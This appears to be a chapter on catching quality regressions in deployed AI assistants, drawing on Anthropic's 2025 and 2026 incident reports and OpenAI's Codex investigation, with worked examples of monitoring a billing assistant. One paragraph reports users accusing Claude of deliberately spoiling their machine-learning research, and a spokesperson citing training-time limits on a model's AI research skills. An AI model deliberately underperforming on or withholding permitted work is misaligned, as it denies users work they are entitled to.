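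A developer can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version of a model instead of using its general name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered names, but only five documented a name that stays fixed to one version, and only two published a list showing which version each general name currently points to. A fixed name also doesn't prevent changes to other parts of the product, such as the standing instructions given to the model. In three incidents in 2025, the standing instructions for Grok, the chatbot on X, changed without authorisation or through a faulty update.

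### Three faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025

Servers can also change what a model writes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how this happened to Claude in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
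| Token selection | 25 or 26 August | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of the choice | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it much more common, and in the peak hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. That share is so high because each person sends many messages. If 1% of messages were misrouted independently, someone who sent 36 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

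The errors were not independent, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the previous message. One user could get several poor answers in a row while a colleague noticed nothing. The misrouting rate also varied by platform. Among customers who reached Claude through Amazon, it peaked at 0.18%.

The token-selection fault traced back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

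Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evals, has engineers spot-check the results, and releases to small "canary" groups first. None of this caught the faults in time. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evals and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which makes them hard to detect with a test that scores only the final result.

Even with better evals, a canary release would have been a weak check on the routing fault. If misrouted requests failed 40% of the time and the rest 8% (both rates are invented), misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall failure rate from 8% to less than 8.3%. The serious damage came more than three weeks later, from a change that nobody expected to affect quality.

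### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The faults of March and April 2026 lay in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes, none of which affected developers who called the models directly through the API:

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used medium reasoning effort by default instead of high, because long thinking could make the program look frozen.
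- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug made Claude forget its earlier reasoning. Engineers had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program instead cleared it at every later turn.
- From 16 to 20 April, the standing instructions limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response.

The length limit is the clearest example of a change whose harm was missed because the evals were too narrow. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no regression. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evals, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company then withdrew the limit. Evals also need enough cases to detect small drops. With the variance assumed earlier for the billing assistant, a paired eval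 would need about 520 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop.

The forgetting bug got past human and automated code reviews, ordinary software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it inside the company. Anthropic calls this a corner case, but idle sessions were common for the developer Willison (2026), who comments on the company's account in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Willison had 11 of them open and estimated that they took up more prompting time than new sessions. Anthropic could have learned how common such sessions are by measuring how often users resume old ones.

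The change in reasoning effort is different because Anthropic's evals did detect its effect, which was slightly lower intelligence in exchange for much shorter waits. The company judged this worthwhile, but users cared more about the lost quality than it expected. The mistake was in the standard for release, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* lists the change among the issues that internal testing failed to catch.

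### Why users noticed first, and why they were hard to understand

Users try a product in far more conditions than its developers do. Evals tend to start with a clean session, and many of Anthropic's staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Users also see their own results over time. Someone whose requests keep going to a faulty server sees repeated bad results that barely change the company's average.

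But a popular product gets complaints every day, even when nothing is wrong. Anthropic says that in both incidents the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The faults overlapped and affected different people at different times, so the reports contradicted each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August 2025, nobody immediately connected them with a routine server change made that day.

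Users can also notice a real problem but mistake its cause. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes how Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and concluded that Claude had shifted from reading files first to editing them straight away. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that in February the program had stopped showing users Claude's thinking. Saved sessions therefore lacked the thinking even when it had occurred, which had probably affected the analysis. But Cherny confirmed that two other changes had affected how much Claude thought, including the lower default effort that Anthropic later called a mistake.

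Some of the other evidence was weaker. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. Two earlier Claude models did so in 51% and 50%, so the tests show a persistent weakness and hardly any decline.

Sometimes much of the change is in how people use the product. OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding assistant, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault but several small ones, including older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also begun connecting more tools, and more of their sessions grew so long that Codex had to summarise the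 conversation and start again from the summary. Evals confirmed that repeated summaries made Codex less accurate. Part of the decline users noticed was therefore real, even though the same short task would have gone as well as before.

User reports are least useful for revealing a company's motives. Many Claude Code users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, which the company denied. In November 2026, some users accused Claude of deliberately spoiling their machine-learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers to such research questions when serving them, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. An outsider who saw only poor answers could not tell whether a deliberate limit or a bug had caused them.

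### How an average hides a broken group

The billing team can find some faults before its customers do by grading a sample of live answers each week. Suppose the released version of the invented assistant fails 8% of the time and the team grades 400 random answers a week. It sets an alarm three standard errors above the normal rate:

$$8\% + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{400}} \approx 12.1\%$$

In a normal week this gives a false alarm about 0.2% of the time. Now an update to the company's old phone app stops it from passing on the customer's record. The app carries 5% of the traffic, and its users start getting bad answers 40% of the time. The overall failure rate becomes

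$$0.95 \times 8\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 9.6\%.$$

That is well below the alarm threshold, so the alarm would go off in only about 5% of weeks. The team would wait 20 weeks on average for it to go off, and each week users would get about 2,000 bad answers instead of 400. Pooling four weeks of grades and adjusting the threshold to match raises the chance of detection only to about 28%.

Grading 100 answers from the app shows the fault at once, since about 40 would be bad where the team expects eight. This doesn't require any extra grading:

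| How the team uses 400 grades a week (invented) | Chance of an alarm each week |
|---|---|
| One failure rate for all 400 random answers | About 5% |
| The same 400, with a separate rate for the roughly 20 from the app | About 87% |
| 100 answers from the app and 300 from everyone else | Almost 100% |

The alarm thresholds in the second and third rows are again three standard errors above 8%, so they are higher for smaller samples. Taking 100 answers from the app raises the standard error of the reweighted overall rate only slightly, from 1.36 to 1.49 points in a normal week.

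The team can check many small groups within the random sample and grade more answers from any that look bad, since it can't take 100 answers from every group it can think of. With 20 groups of 20 answers each, at least one group would trigger a false alarm in about 7% of weeks, which is tolerable if the team responds by grading another 100 answers. Groups differ in their normal failure rates, so the team should compare each group's rate with that group's past rate.

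The choice of groups limits which faults this can find. Anthropic's routing fault depended on which server handled a request, so dividing the traffic by country or subscription would have revealed little. The billing team should record the app, language, topic, conversation length, model version and, if it runs its own servers, the machine that produced each answer. The Codex team changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware, and it also looked for links between hardware and user retention. User behaviour can help locate a fault, but a steady figure is weak evidence that quality has held up. LinkedIn's engagement metric barely moved when its search results got much worse.

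Serious failures are too rare for a weekly rate to be useful. The team should instead look into every false refund rule it finds and keep running its targeted questions about rules.

### A routine for the billing assistant

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend grouping fixed cases by the risk they test and setting a separate threshold for each group, so that a new failure shows up even if the overall score improves. In a small trial with 25 coding prompts, Claude models' database and login code stayed stable between versions, while their output on tasks that required JSON changed more. Sonnet 4 also passed every test on a database function one day and failed one of them the next, and the researchers suspected an unannounced change by the provider. Ordinary variation could explain a single failure just as well, so the billing team should do A/A runs of its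 reference cases before setting an alarm.

These runs have to use the live product, because a copy of the assistant on an engineer's computer won't have the faulty server or the old phone app. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic decided to run quality evals continuously on the systems that serve customers.

The team should record the versions of the model, prompt, code, rubric and judge that produced each score. When it changes judges, it should run the old and new ones on the same stored answers, together with some that people have graded, and mark the change on the chart. If the provider is about to retire the old judge, the team has to run this comparison while both are still available.

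A gradual rollout limits the number of people a bad version can reach. The billing team might give a new version 1% of its traffic, then 10%, then half. At 1%, the new version would produce 1,000 answers in the first week. If people graded 200 of them, with the alarm again set at three standard errors above 8%, they would have about an 80% chance of catching a version that failed twice as often. They would probably miss a much smaller increase in failures, or a fault that affected only a few of the 1,000 answers.

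Finding faults after release takes time as well as traffic. After the 2026 incident, Anthropic promised "soak periods", in which a change that might reduce quality runs for a while before wider release. The period has to be long enough for the fault to appear. An hour of inactivity was enough to trigger Claude Code's forgetting bug, but a billing customer who believes a false cancellation rule may not discover the mistake until the next monthly charge.

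If an alarm sounds, the team should be able to restore the previous version immediately and investigate afterwards. Anthropic did this with the token-selection code for Sonnet 4, although it never managed to reproduce the fault on that model. To roll back, the team needs the old prompt, code and settings, and a provider that still offers the old model. It should store the refund policy separately so that restoring last month's version doesn't also restore last month's refund window. The company also has to find and contact customers who have already received a false rule, because a rollback doesn't correct what they were told.

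Users' reports can improve the tests even when they don't show how common a fault is. For each report, the team should record the time, the versions and the customer's group, then try the question several times. If the fault reappears, the team should add the question to its reference cases, along with a few variations to check that the fix works for other wordings. The pattern of reports can also help the team decide which answers to grade. Suppose 20 customers complain in a week, and six of them use the old phone app, which handles 5% of traffic. The team would expect about one complaint from the app's users, so it has good reason to grade some of the app's answers, unless those users always complain this much.

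People can report bad answers only if they read them. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious when a person works with Claude Code directly, but in an automated process it may not surface until three tasks later. A team running such a process needs its own checks at each step.

The company should also tell users what it knows during an incident. Seven weeks passed between the change in Claude Code's reasoning effort and Anthropic's full explanation. Nolan reports that Anthropic at first implied nothing was wrong, and that some users felt "gaslit". A software executive quoted by LeadDev argues that companies should say they are investigating even before they know the cause. Doing so would probably also bring better reports from users, since people who blame themselves for a problem have less reason to report it.

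Privacy limits how much of this a team can do. Billing conversations contain names, payments and sometimes the reasons someone is short of money. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones users haven't submitted as feedback. It says this slowed the 2025 investigation because engineers couldn't examine the answers that had gone wrong. Users still had good reason to want these restrictions.

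The billing company can ask customers who report a problem for permission to read their conversations, and let only a few trained graders see a random sample of the rest, with names and card details removed. Graders still need the customer's record, so some personal details will remain. To cover more conversations, a judge model could grade them inside the company's secure system and report only the number of failures in each group. The company would have to merge very small groups, since a count for three customers might identify one of them. From these counts, the team would know that the old app's answers had got worse, and could use test accounts to reproduce the fault without opening more customers' conversations.
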